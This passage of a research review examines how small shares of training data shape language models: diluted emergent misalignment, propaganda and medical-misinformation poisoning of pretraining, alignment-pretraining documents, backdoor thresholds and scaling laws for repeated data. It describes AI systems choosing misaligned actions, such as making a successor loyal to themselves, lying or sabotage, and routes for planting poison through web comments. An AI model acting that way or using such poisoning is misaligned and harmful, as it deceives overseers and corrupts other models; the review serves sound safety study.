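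Inspecting the model's activations might reveal misalignment that the questions don't detect, as the early rise in the "toxic persona" feature suggests, but dilution can weaken these internal signs too. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces of its subject in a model's activations, even when it processes unrelated text. Adding only one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced these traces significantly. They tested this on models that had learned false facts, not on misaligned ones, and their method differs from the one OpenAI used.

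### The total rate of misbehaviour

Dubiński and colleagues accept that dilution still makes a model behave better overall. The remedies they studied often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and also reduce it when the cue is present.

Their figures for GPT-4o show how large the benefit can be. If a share *q* of prompts contains the cue, the total rate of misaligned answers is

*q* · (rate with the cue) + (1 − *q*) · (rate without it)

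If one prompt in ten resembles the coding examples, a model trained only on insecure code gives misaligned answers to 24.5% of all prompts (65% of those that resemble the examples and 20% of the rest). A model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code does so for at most 2.6% (22.3% and at most 0.4%, respectively). Even if every prompt resembled the examples, dilution would cut the rate by about two-thirds. These totals apply to open-ended questions that invite a misaligned answer, so they would be lower in ordinary use.

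The objection to this reply is that dilution makes misalignment harder to detect. In a test of 800 answers to ordinary questions, the undiluted model would give about 160 misaligned answers, and no developer would release it. The diluted model would give three at most, which a developer could easily attribute to mistakes by the judge. A total of 2.6% in a released model may therefore do more harm than 24.5% in a model that is never released. Evans considers even a 5% rate of sabotage or lying completely unacceptable.

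The average also doesn't show who is affected. People who use a model only for programming could include the cue in nearly every prompt. A developer who knew that the training data included insecure code could test for the cue's effect by putting the standard questions in a coding format. But fine-tuning data often comes from many teams and outside suppliers, and a developer who doesn't know which part is bad has no obvious way to guess the cue.

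## 2026: Small fractions of pretraining text shift opinions and values

A backdoor's trigger rarely occurs in clean data, so a model learns how to respond to it almost entirely from the poisoned examples. But pretraining text contains plenty of medical advice, stories about robots and comparisons of car makers, so text that an attacker or developer adds to shift a model's opinions or values has to compete with what is already there.

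In the two-parameter model, this is the case without a trigger, where the fitted rate equals the fraction of examples that show the behaviour. The relevant fraction, though, is the share of the text on the same subject, not the share of the whole mixture. Suppose the pretraining data contain *M* tokens on some question, and a share *a* of them takes a particular side. Someone then adds *k* tokens that all take that side. A model that reproduces the balance of the text will take that side at the rate

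(*aM* + *k*) / (*M* + *k*)

If the original text was evenly divided, adding a tenth as much one-sided text raises the rate from 50% to 55%. Adding an equal amount raises it to 75%, and adding ten times as much raises it to 95%. This curve is much more gradual than the one for the illustrative backdoor in the first section, which went from 2% to 90% with sixteen times as many poisoned examples. But *M* can be small. Few web pages compare the after-sales service of Boeing and Airbus, so one-sided text could outweigh them even if it made up a tiny part of the mixture.

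### Propaganda in public comments

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured such a curve. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each experiment, they mixed copies of 40 of these texts into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

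The researchers tested the models on 20 further texts that were not in the training data. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the favourable answer and to the same answer with the two names swapped. Models trained on clean data preferred the favoured name 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added. The amounts of training text are calculated from the researchers' ratio of about 40 tokens per parameter.

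| Model | Training text | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens | 0.1%, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 2.6 billion tokens | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 10 billion | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

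In the smallest model, each tenfold increase in the dose added between 6 and 9 points, with no sign of a threshold. In the largest, the lowest dose already produced more than half of the full effect, and the last tenfold increase added almost nothing. At the highest dose, every model preferred the favoured name between 71% and 74% of the time, well short of the 100% that the formula approaches. Repetition may be the reason, because extra copies of a text add no new arguments that could carry over to the test questions. At roughly 50 tokens per text, the lowest dose for the smallest model contains each of the 40 texts about 13 times, and the highest dose for the largest model contains each about 26,000 times.

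The formula predicts that the same fraction should have the same effect in every model, because the competing text grows with the poison. But at 0.001%, the effect was almost four times greater in the largest model than in the smallest. The number of poisoned tokens predicts the shift better than the fraction does. The 65-million-parameter model moved by 9.5 points after about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and the 709-million-parameter model moved by 11.1 points after about 280,000, even though it had trained on eleven times as much text. With ten times as many poisoned tokens, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points.

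So the count may matter more than the fraction even for opinions, where there is no trigger. However, model size and the amount of text grew together, as in Souly and colleagues' main pretraining experiment, so the effect of model size could again hide any weakening caused by the competing text.

Fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety data removed much of the shift, and removed more of it in larger models. At the highest dose, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and about 14% in the largest. After fine-tuning, the three doses moved the largest model by 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points, so the dose no longer made a clear difference. Texts without labels such as "Q" and "A" are harder for a filter to recognise. They worked about as well as labelled texts before fine-tuning, but had no effect on the largest model afterwards.

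This is more reassuring than the 2024 pretraining experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, where the same 0.1% was enough for a preference for one product or claim to survive fine-tuning and preference training. Most of their models were larger, so size alone doesn't explain why the effect faded here.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how much propaganda could get into a training set through public comment sections, using simulations instead of posting on real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. About 72% of the comments they inserted into copies of such pages survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the quality filters used for Olmo 3. Multiplying these three rates suggests that about 0.13% of all pages could carry inserted comments into the training set.

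That is twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the Olmo 3 data, but the share of tokens would be much smaller because the inserted comments averaged 38 words. If a typical page has 1,000 words, an attacker who reached every available page would control about 0.005% of the text, which is between the two lower doses in the table.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In the simulations, about two-thirds of the false or one-sided claims kept their meaning after rewriting, but rewriting removed poison that reads less like natural text, such as text meant to make a model produce gibberish. Propaganda may therefore be more likely than a backdoor to reach the training data, though it may have less effect once there.

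### Medical misinformation

According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Alber and colleagues trained a model on data containing 0.001% medical misinformation in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. This increased harmful answers by 4.8% but did not change the model's scores on standard language tests.

NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, says the attacks target particular medical topics. The false text is 0.001% of the whole training mixture, but it would make up a far larger share of the text on those topics. General tests contain few questions on any one of these topics, so they would be unlikely to detect the damage.

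Alber and colleagues also developed a defence that checks a model's answers against a database of established relationships between medical concepts, without needing to find the poison. According to the review, it caught about 92% of the harmful answers, and about 81% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

### What models read about AI

Pretraining text also describes AI systems, often as behaving badly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model acting as an AI assistant imitates the behaviour described. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining.

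The test has 4,174 questions, each offering an AI system one acceptable and one misaligned course of action. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety.

For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction. Either set made up about 1% of the training tokens. The researchers generated no documents for the 1,503 questions based on the textbook, so those questions tested whether the effect spread.

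| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Plus 1% about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Plus 1% about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining text but left the model with little information about how an AI should behave. Combining the filter with the good examples gave 4% on both sets of questions, only slightly better than the good examples alone.

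Although one per cent is a small fraction, it comes to 5.5 billion tokens in millions of documents, far more than the 420,000 tokens in 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor. It is also a substantial share of the text on the subject. The 5 billion tokens added during pretraining equal about a tenth of what the deliberately broad filter flagged as being about AI. Text about an AI choosing between obedience and power is much rarer, so the new documents may well have outnumbered it.

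According to the formula, lowering the rate from 45% to 9% would take four times as much new text as already existed on these choices. The same amount of text about misbehaving AI should have raised the rate to 89%, but the rate reached only 51%, and a model that guessed would score 50%. The balance of the text alone therefore cannot explain both results.

The order of training explains part of the difference. Early in midtraining, the rate of misaligned choices fell substantially in the model trained on bad examples, although the proportion of bad examples in its data had not changed. Tice and colleagues had no clear explanation for this. The bad examples had a much stronger effect when the researchers added them only later.

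### Half a billion tokens at the end

In the later experiments, Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens of the new documents, a tenth of the original amount. The documents went either into midtraining, where they made up about 1% of the data, or into a final one-billion-token stage, where they made up half. The table gives the results for the matched questions before and after further training, which consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then preference training.

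| Added text | When | Misaligned choices before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 35% |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AI | Midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Well-behaved AI | Final stage only | 1% | 15% |
| Misbehaving AI | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misbehaving AI | Midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Misbehaving AI | Final stage only | 74% | 46% |

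Before fine-tuning, smaller amounts of text added late in training had more effect than ten times as much text spread throughout. The final-stage documents made up about 0.09% of all the tokens the model had seen. Their share of the data at the end of training is a better guide to their effect than their overall fraction or number, since little or no other text follows to reverse the change. The bad examples also affected the unmatched questions this time, raising the rate from 40% to 60% when added in midtraining and to 68% when added in the final stage.

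After fine-tuning and preference training, the good examples worked best if they had been included throughout, but including them in the final stage worked almost as well. All three models trained on them still made fewer misaligned choices than the model without them. Training on a further 730 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions hardly changed the rates of misaligned choices. Adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

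Each model cost about $35,000 to train, so each condition had only one. Differences of a few points could be due to chance, but a fall from 45% to 9% is unlikely to be.

### Documents that resemble the test

The main objection to these results is that the researchers wrote the documents to match the test. A model trained on thousands of accounts of an AI declining to seize power might learn only which answer to choose on such questions.

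The rate fell just as sharply on the unmatched questions, which partly addresses this. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and they cover similar dangers. The preferred answers are also easy to recognise. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

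Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance may be the main reason their documents worked so well. They also added about 880 million tokens of classic stories rewritten to include a kind and reliable AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the targeted documents did. Fiction may contain less information per token about how an AI should act, since much of it describes plot and scenery.

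Other tests also suggest a narrow effect. The good examples barely changed the models' answers to questions about general personality traits. They did not protect against emergent misalignment either. All four main models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) likewise reports that training on synthetic documents did not prevent emergent misalignment in models that learned to cheat on their tasks.

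The benefit may also shrink in models with more thorough training. The published 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which was trained without any of these documents, made misaligned choices on 15% of the matched questions, close to the 13% of the best model in the table. It had trained on more than ten times as much text and had also gone through reinforcement learning.

### 164 examples against 190 million tokens

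In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training can override values learned from documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships' crews to trading runs. One set of documents described AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules, and another described ones that choose the cheapest crew.

They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. They then fine-tuned each version on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted in later tests, the version trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version trained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

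The researchers then replaced 164 (2%) of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. The midtraining documents contained thousands of times more tokens than the 164 examples.

In this case, a small part of the data supplied the whole gradient in one direction, because both motives fitted the other 8,028 examples equally well. Training on those examples therefore did nothing to preserve the motive the model had learned earlier. Varying the amount of midtraining, up to a billion tokens, changed the model's behaviour less than varying the fine-tuning examples did.

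The model that had mostly stopped following the charter still described and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

The documents had some lasting benefit when fine-tuning did not contradict them. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. Training on the documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing an AI following them.

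Results from other researchers also differ on whether such effects last through later training. According to Baines and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI found in March 2026 that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when they trained models to reason. In May, researchers at Anthropic reported that the effects of training on documents about a model's principles could persist through reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues ran most of their own conditions only once, and developers may have better unpublished methods.

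### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

Developers can also change what pretraining text teaches about harmful subjects. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this for a model with 1.7 billion parameters in *Safety Pretraining*. The dose was not small, since the rewritten text alone came to more than 100 billion tokens, but the work is relevant here because it compares adding good text with removing bad text.

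The researchers scored web text for harmfulness, then rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain the dangers or the history. They turned the most harmful ones into conversations in which someone refuses a request, and into educational articles on why such behaviour is wrong. After pretraining, every model received the same fine-tuning, which included safety examples, and was then trained on mathematics problems.

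| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus warning markers | 8.4% |

Removing harmful text made the model less safe, probably because it had less opportunity to learn what harm looks like. The last row includes a change to how the model writes its answers. During pretraining, the researchers inserted a special marker throughout harmful passages. When the model generated an answer, they discarded continuations that seemed likely to lead to the marker. Because they added the measures one after another, the table does not show how well each would work alone.

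Before the mathematics training, all the models answered almost no harmful requests, because the safety examples had taught them to refuse. Training on mathematics problems weakened those refusals, as harmless fine-tuning did in the earlier experiments, and the models then differed in how many harmful requests they answered, depending on their pretraining.

### When to start adding safety data

Maini and colleagues used the rewritten text from the beginning of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. The models saw only safe text until then, and a fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

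With ordinary generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were usually the safest, both before and after fine-tuning. After the mathematics training, starting at around 20% worked best. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining, which agrees with the earlier result. But when the researchers used the warning markers to steer generation, starting at the beginning worked best, perhaps because the model had more time to learn what the markers meant.

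Starting the safety data later also meant using less of it in total, so the experiment changed both timing and quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing itself matters. They propose that a model may use safety data better once it has learned general language and facts, but they did not test this.

All three schedules with safety data continued it until pretraining finished, so these results do not necessarily conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, who got the largest immediate effect by adding documents at the very end. The experiment shows when to begin adding safety data, but not whether its effect would last if the data stopped early.

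### Toxic text that makes correction easier

Adding bad text to the training data can sometimes make a model easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, plus posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive language. They kept the amount of web text fixed and varied the share of 4chan posts in the mixture from 0% to 25%.

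As expected, the posts made the models more toxic straight after pretraining. But the models also became better at recognising toxic text, and their activations separated it more clearly from other text. The researchers used this separation to *steer* the models by shifting their activations away from the direction associated with toxicity during generation. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. Toxicity scores run from 0 (least toxic) to 100 (most toxic).

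| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan posts | Toxicity, 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the model trained on 4chan. The fairest comparison is therefore between the 4chan model with weak steering and the clean model with strong steering. The 4chan model was still less toxic, at 16.3 against 19.8, and predicted ordinary text better.

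The benefit peaked at around 10% with steering and between 10% and 15% with preference optimisation, then declined. Li, Chen and colleagues warn that the best amount probably depends on the model and the data. They never varied the amount of clean text, so it is also unclear whether the best amount is a fraction of the data or a fixed number of tokens. Ten per cent of this mixture is about 2 billion tokens, but 10% of the Olmo 3 pretraining data would be nearly 600 billion.

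They explain the result by how models store concepts. A model has fewer internal dimensions than concepts to represent, so a rare concept may share a direction with unrelated concepts, and suppressing the rare one then damages the others too. More examples give the rare concept a more distinct direction. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the overlap between a rare pattern and the others fell as the pattern became more common.

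Tice and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in their experiment. After fine-tuning and preference training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained without them. When they added such documents only in midtraining or the final stage, the rate stayed at about 45%, so any such benefit seems to depend on the documents coming early.

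## 2022 to 2026: Overall quality and stored facts follow the fraction

A small part of the training data can make a model worse at predicting text in general. A model can also train on a small collection of facts for a long time and remember almost none of them. In both cases the fraction matters much more than for backdoors, because the small part competes with the rest of the data for the same parameters.

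### Reading the same text a hundred times

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main runs, 90% of the tokens appeared only once and the other 10% came from repeating a small sample. When the sample held 100 million tokens (0.1% of the total) and was repeated 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model predicted fresh text only about as well as a model half its size.

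Repetition raises the dose without adding documents. The number of passes through the sample is

passes = fraction of training tokens × total training tokens / distinct tokens in the sample

which here is 10% × 100 billion / 100 million = 100. Each extra pass increases the sample's fraction of the tokens and the number of training steps that contain it, but the number of distinct documents stays the same.

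The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of passes. A large sample read a few times is almost as good as fresh text, and a tiny one read thousands of times takes little capacity to memorise. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that samples in between do the most harm because a model can memorise them, but only by using much of its capacity. In support of this, the damage peaked around the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero. Larger models reached that point after fewer passes. With about 1,220 passes, the worst damage was in models with 10 to 100 million parameters, and with 122 passes it was in models with around a billion.

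Repeated text harmed some abilities more than others. When it made up 3% of the training tokens, it reduced a model's effective size on ordinary text by at most 15%. But on a test made of one paragraph copied eleven times, where a model only has to detect the repetition and continue it, the same models could do as badly as models a third of their size.

Performance on ordinary text fell further as repeated tokens made up a larger fraction of the training data. At 3%, the drop was equivalent to shrinking the model by at most 15%, and at 10%, by about half. But every run used 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fraction from that of the absolute number of repeated tokens.

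Repetition can still help a model learn the repeated subject. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that developers often repeat only selected subjects within a mixture. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this in more than 2,000 training runs, many of which mixed a limited amount of German with fresh English text. The models' German kept improving for up to 15 to 20 passes through the German text, after which they began to *overfit*, getting worse at new German text while memorising the old. When all the data repeats, the usual advice is to stop at about four passes.

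The number of passes predicted when overfitting began, and the fraction alone did not. A mixture with 20% German could be safe with a large German source and harmful with a small one. To describe the diminishing returns, Sedova and colleagues treat *r* passes through a source as worth

1 + *s* · (1 − exp(−(*r* − 1)/*s*))

passes through fresh text, where *s* is a constant fitted to the results. If *s* were 10, twenty passes would be worth 9.5 fresh ones, and no number of passes would be worth more than 11. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) uses a different formula, in which repeated text keeps helping but also adds a cost that grows faster than the number of passes. This cost is steeper for larger models and smaller sources.

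### A critical fraction for stored facts

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured how many facts a model learns from a small source in its training data. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and mixed them with educational web pages. They counted a fact as learned if the model could complete a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with the exact answer.

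A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies in the mixture, learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up between 10% and 25% of the data. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies stayed near zero up to 30% and then reached 80% accuracy at 40%. When the fraction was fixed and model size varied, accuracy likewise stayed near zero up to a critical size and then quickly rose above 60%.

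Training for longer hardly helped. At a fraction of 20%, the researchers trained the smaller model for sixteen times as long. It saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still close to zero.

In the two-parameter model, halving the fraction would double the training needed. Gu, Lyu and colleagues found this pattern at fractions above 40%, but at lower fractions the training needed grew exponentially or faster. An exponential curve fitted to the higher fractions predicted less than half the training the model needed at 25%. The number of times a model sees a fact is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will remember it.

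### What a model stores when space is short

Gu, Lyu and colleagues propose limited capacity as the explanation. They cite an estimate that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. To minimise its average loss, a model should use each bit where it lowers the loss most, much as someone packing a small bag takes the items with the most value for their size.

Suppose a model has capacity *m*, and its loss on web text is *C* + *A* · *m*^(−α), where *C*, *A* and α are constants. One more bit spent on web text then lowers that loss by about α*A* · *m*^(−α−1). One more bit spent on the biographies lowers the loss on biographical text by *p*, the frequency with which each fact comes up there. If biographies are a fraction *e* of the mixture, the first fact is worth storing only when

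*e* · *p* > (1 − *e*) · α*A* · *m*^(−α−1)

Below that fraction, the best possible model stores no biographies. Further training doesn't change this, because neither side of the formula depends on the length of training. The facts are all equally frequent, so they become worth storing at about the same fraction, which explains the sudden jump. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so both the right-hand side of the formula and the critical fraction are smaller.

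The formula implies that a developer could teach a model more facts by removing some of them from the training data. With *S* equally frequent facts, *p* is proportional to 1/*S*, so the critical fraction is proportional to *S*. Gu, Lyu and colleagues tested this with the 1.28 million biographies. A model trained on all of them learned almost none. Keeping a random 56% and showing each one more often raised accuracy to 40%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero. They also added short summaries of the key facts to real Wikipedia biographies, equal to 30% of the original text. This increased the number of facts learned roughly twentyfold, even though biographies still made up the same fraction of the mixture.

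The researchers tested how the threshold depends on model size by varying how often each of 10,000 biographies appeared. The lowest frequency at which models learned a biography was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, close to the 1.28 that the theory predicted. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts that appeared roughly one-fourteenth as often. Larger models in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families likewise tended to know about more obscure subjects.

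The theory assumes a perfectly trained model, and the experiments used uniform, artificial text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues expect the jump to be less visible in a real source such as Wikipedia, where some facts are harder to learn than others, though each fact may still have its own threshold.

### Why a backdoor can stay above the threshold

A model can learn a backdoor from 250 documents yet learn nothing from a source that makes up a quarter of its training mixture, mainly because the backdoor requires it to store much less information. The 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million separate facts, and learning one of them doesn't help with the others. A simple backdoor is a single rule that applies to every poisoned document, and learning it probably lowers the loss on many tokens in each.

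A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If 320,000 biographies need about 30% of the mixture, and the requirement is proportional to their number, one biography needs about one token in a million. The 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues made up 35 tokens in a million for their smallest model and 1.6 in a million for their largest. Both are above the threshold for a model with 70 million parameters, and theirs were between 9 and 190 times larger, so their thresholds should be far lower. (A backdoor is not a biography, so this gives only the order of magnitude.)

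The capacity argument could also help explain why the number of poisoned documents required hardly changed with model size. The largest of those models had 22 times as many parameters as the smallest, so by the measured power law its threshold would be about 35 times lower, while its poisoned fraction was only 22 times lower. A fixed number of documents would stay above the threshold as long as models and datasets grew together. If only the dataset kept growing, the poisoned fraction would eventually fall below the threshold, but the dataset sizes Souly and colleagues tested for a given model varied only fourfold, which may be too narrow a range to show this.

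### A power law for lost quality

Backdoor studies usually check that a poisoned model still works normally on clean text. Halder and colleagues focused on how quickly quality on clean text declines as the poisoned fraction rises. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 9 to 40 billion tokens of web text. Much like the backdoors in earlier studies, the poison consisted of conversations in which a trigger was followed by gibberish or a French translation. But the researchers used larger fractions than those studies and tested the models on ordinary text without the trigger.

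For every poisoned model they trained a clean one of the same size, for the same number of tokens, and compared the perplexity of the two on clean text. The relative increase was approximately

perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model − 1 ≈ *C* · *e*^*a*

where *e* is the poisoned fraction of the tokens. The exponent *a* determines how much a developer gains by removing poison. If *a* is 1, removing nine-tenths of the poison removes nine-tenths of the damage. If *a* is 2, it removes 99%.

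The fitted exponents were not whole numbers. Both *C* and *a* changed during training, and both were higher for larger models at the end of the planned training. Each model size had only one planned length of training, so the runs do not directly compare a fixed fraction with a fixed number of poisoned documents, and the case for the fraction comes mainly from the theory.

### Why a smooth loss gives an exponent of 2

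Consider a model with one parameter *x*, and measure *x* from the value that is best for clean text. Near that value, the clean loss is shaped like the bottom of a bowl:

clean loss = constant + ½*Hx*²

*H* measures how steep the bowl is. The poison prefers some other value of *x*, so its loss has a slope there, which we can call *g*. The average loss on the mixture is then about

(1 − *e*) · ½*Hx*² + *e* · *gx*

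plus a constant. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives *x* = −*eg* / ((1 − *e*)*H*), or about −*eg*/*H* when *e* is small. The poison moves the parameter by an amount proportional to *e*. But the bottom of a bowl is flat, so the clean loss rises only by

½*H* · (*eg*/*H*)² = *e*²*g*² / (2*H*)

and the exponent is 2. Halder and colleagues proved the same for any number of parameters, provided that the loss is smooth enough (analytic, in mathematical terms) and the clean model sits at a proper minimum.

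The square law that Seddik and Seddik found for clean accuracy has a related cause. To first order, the poison makes one class of clean inputs slightly easier to classify and the other slightly harder, and these changes cancel in the average accuracy. There is no such cancellation in the backdoor's success, which rises in proportion to the poisoned fraction when that fraction is small. A stronger trigger multiplies the effect.

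Real training usually stops before the model reaches a minimum for clean text. The loss still has a slope at that point, so a small shift changes it in proportion to *e*. This gives an exponent of 1 but doesn't explain a fractional exponent.

### When rare examples matter

Halder and colleagues explain this by proposing that the data have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are rare but not negligible. In their solvable model, the chance that an example's strength exceeds *t* is *t*^(−*q*). With *q* = 3, one example in a thousand is stronger than 10 and one in a million is stronger than 100. A smaller *q* means a heavier tail.

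The learner limits the influence of each example to a cap, τ. Lowering the cap reduces the harm each poisoned example can do, but discards useful information from the strongest clean examples. The best cap depends on *e* and grows without limit as the poison becomes rarer, which breaks the smoothness that the proof of the square law requires.

Each example in the solvable model gives information about only one parameter, and the result depends on how many examples each parameter gets.

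If there are only a few examples per parameter, a poisoned one has little clean data to outweigh it. It shifts its parameter by about τ, which adds about τ² to that parameter's squared error. The share of parameters affected is proportional to *e*. The cap itself causes an error in proportion to the chance that a clean example exceeds it, τ^(−*q*). Leaving out constants, the total is

error ≈ τ^(−*q*) + *e*τ²

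The best cap makes the two terms similar in size, so τ is about *e*^(−1/(*q*+2)) and the error is proportional to *e*^(*q*/(*q*+2)). With *q* = 3, the error's exponent is 0.6.

If every parameter has a very large number of examples, each one receives both clean and poisoned data, and the clean data dilute the poison as in Huber's contamination model. The poison shifts every parameter by about *e*τ, and the cap shifts it by about τ^(1−*q*). The error is the square of the total shift:

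error ≈ (τ^(1−*q*) + *e*τ)²

The best cap is now about *e*^(−1/*q*), and the error is proportional to *e*^(2−2/*q*). With *q* = 3, the exponent is 4/3, or 1.33.

The table shows how much of the original damage remains when someone reduces the poisoned fraction.

| Case | Exponent | Poison cut tenfold | Poison cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail (*q* = 3), few examples per parameter | 0.6 | 25% | 6.3% |
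| Smooth loss, away from the minimum | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Heavy tail (*q* = 3), many examples per parameter | 1.33 | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Smooth loss, at the minimum | 2 | 1% | 0.01% |

A data filter that removes 90% of the poison would thus leave a quarter of the damage in the first case and a hundredth in the last. As *q* grows and the tail becomes lighter, the exponent approaches 2 (the value for a smooth loss) when there are many examples per parameter, and 1 when there are few.

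All of these exponents imply that a fixed number of poisoned documents does less harm to overall quality as the clean data grow. If *C* stayed the same, the damage would shrink between the smallest and largest datasets in the 250-document experiment by a factor of about six with an exponent of 0.6, and about sixty with 1.33. In the language-model runs, *C* rose with model size, which would offset part of this reduction.

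### From the solvable model to language models

Halder and colleagues proved the two exponents for their solvable model, and simulations matched the exponents. With *q* = 2, for example, the formulas give 0.5 and 1, and the simulated exponent moved from one to the other as the number of examples per parameter increased.

The application to language models is a conjecture. Ordinary pretraining sets no explicit cap on the influence of examples, but Halder and colleagues suggest that the limited length of training acts as one. Gradient steps converge quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and slowly in nearly flat ones. A longer run makes progress in flatter directions, which helps the model finish learning from clean text but also gives the poison more influence. If nearly flat directions are common enough, this produces a heavy tail. Halder and colleagues estimated the curvature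 of the loss for one model with 168 million parameters after 3 billion tokens and found signs of such a tail, although their numerical method becomes unreliable for the flattest directions.

They also have to assume how the clean and poisoned signals are spread across those directions, and that the real runs lasted about as long as the two effects take to balance. The last assumption is hard to accept because the balancing time depends on the poisoned fraction, whereas the experiments compared different fractions after similar amounts of training. For a run of fixed length, the formula that Halder and colleagues derive contains only terms proportional to *e* and *e*². Over a limited range of fractions, the sum of two such terms can look like a single power between 1 and 2. For instance, the curve has a local exponent of 1.5 where the two terms are equal. The fractional exponents could therefore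 be a blend of the two smooth cases, without a heavy tail.

Training at much lower fractions would help decide between these explanations. The exponent of a blend should approach 1 as the poison becomes rarer. Halder and colleagues' theory also predicts a change at very low fractions, because the number of examples per parameter starts to matter. They therefore warn against extending their fitted law to arbitrarily small amounts of poison.

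## November 2026: Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor

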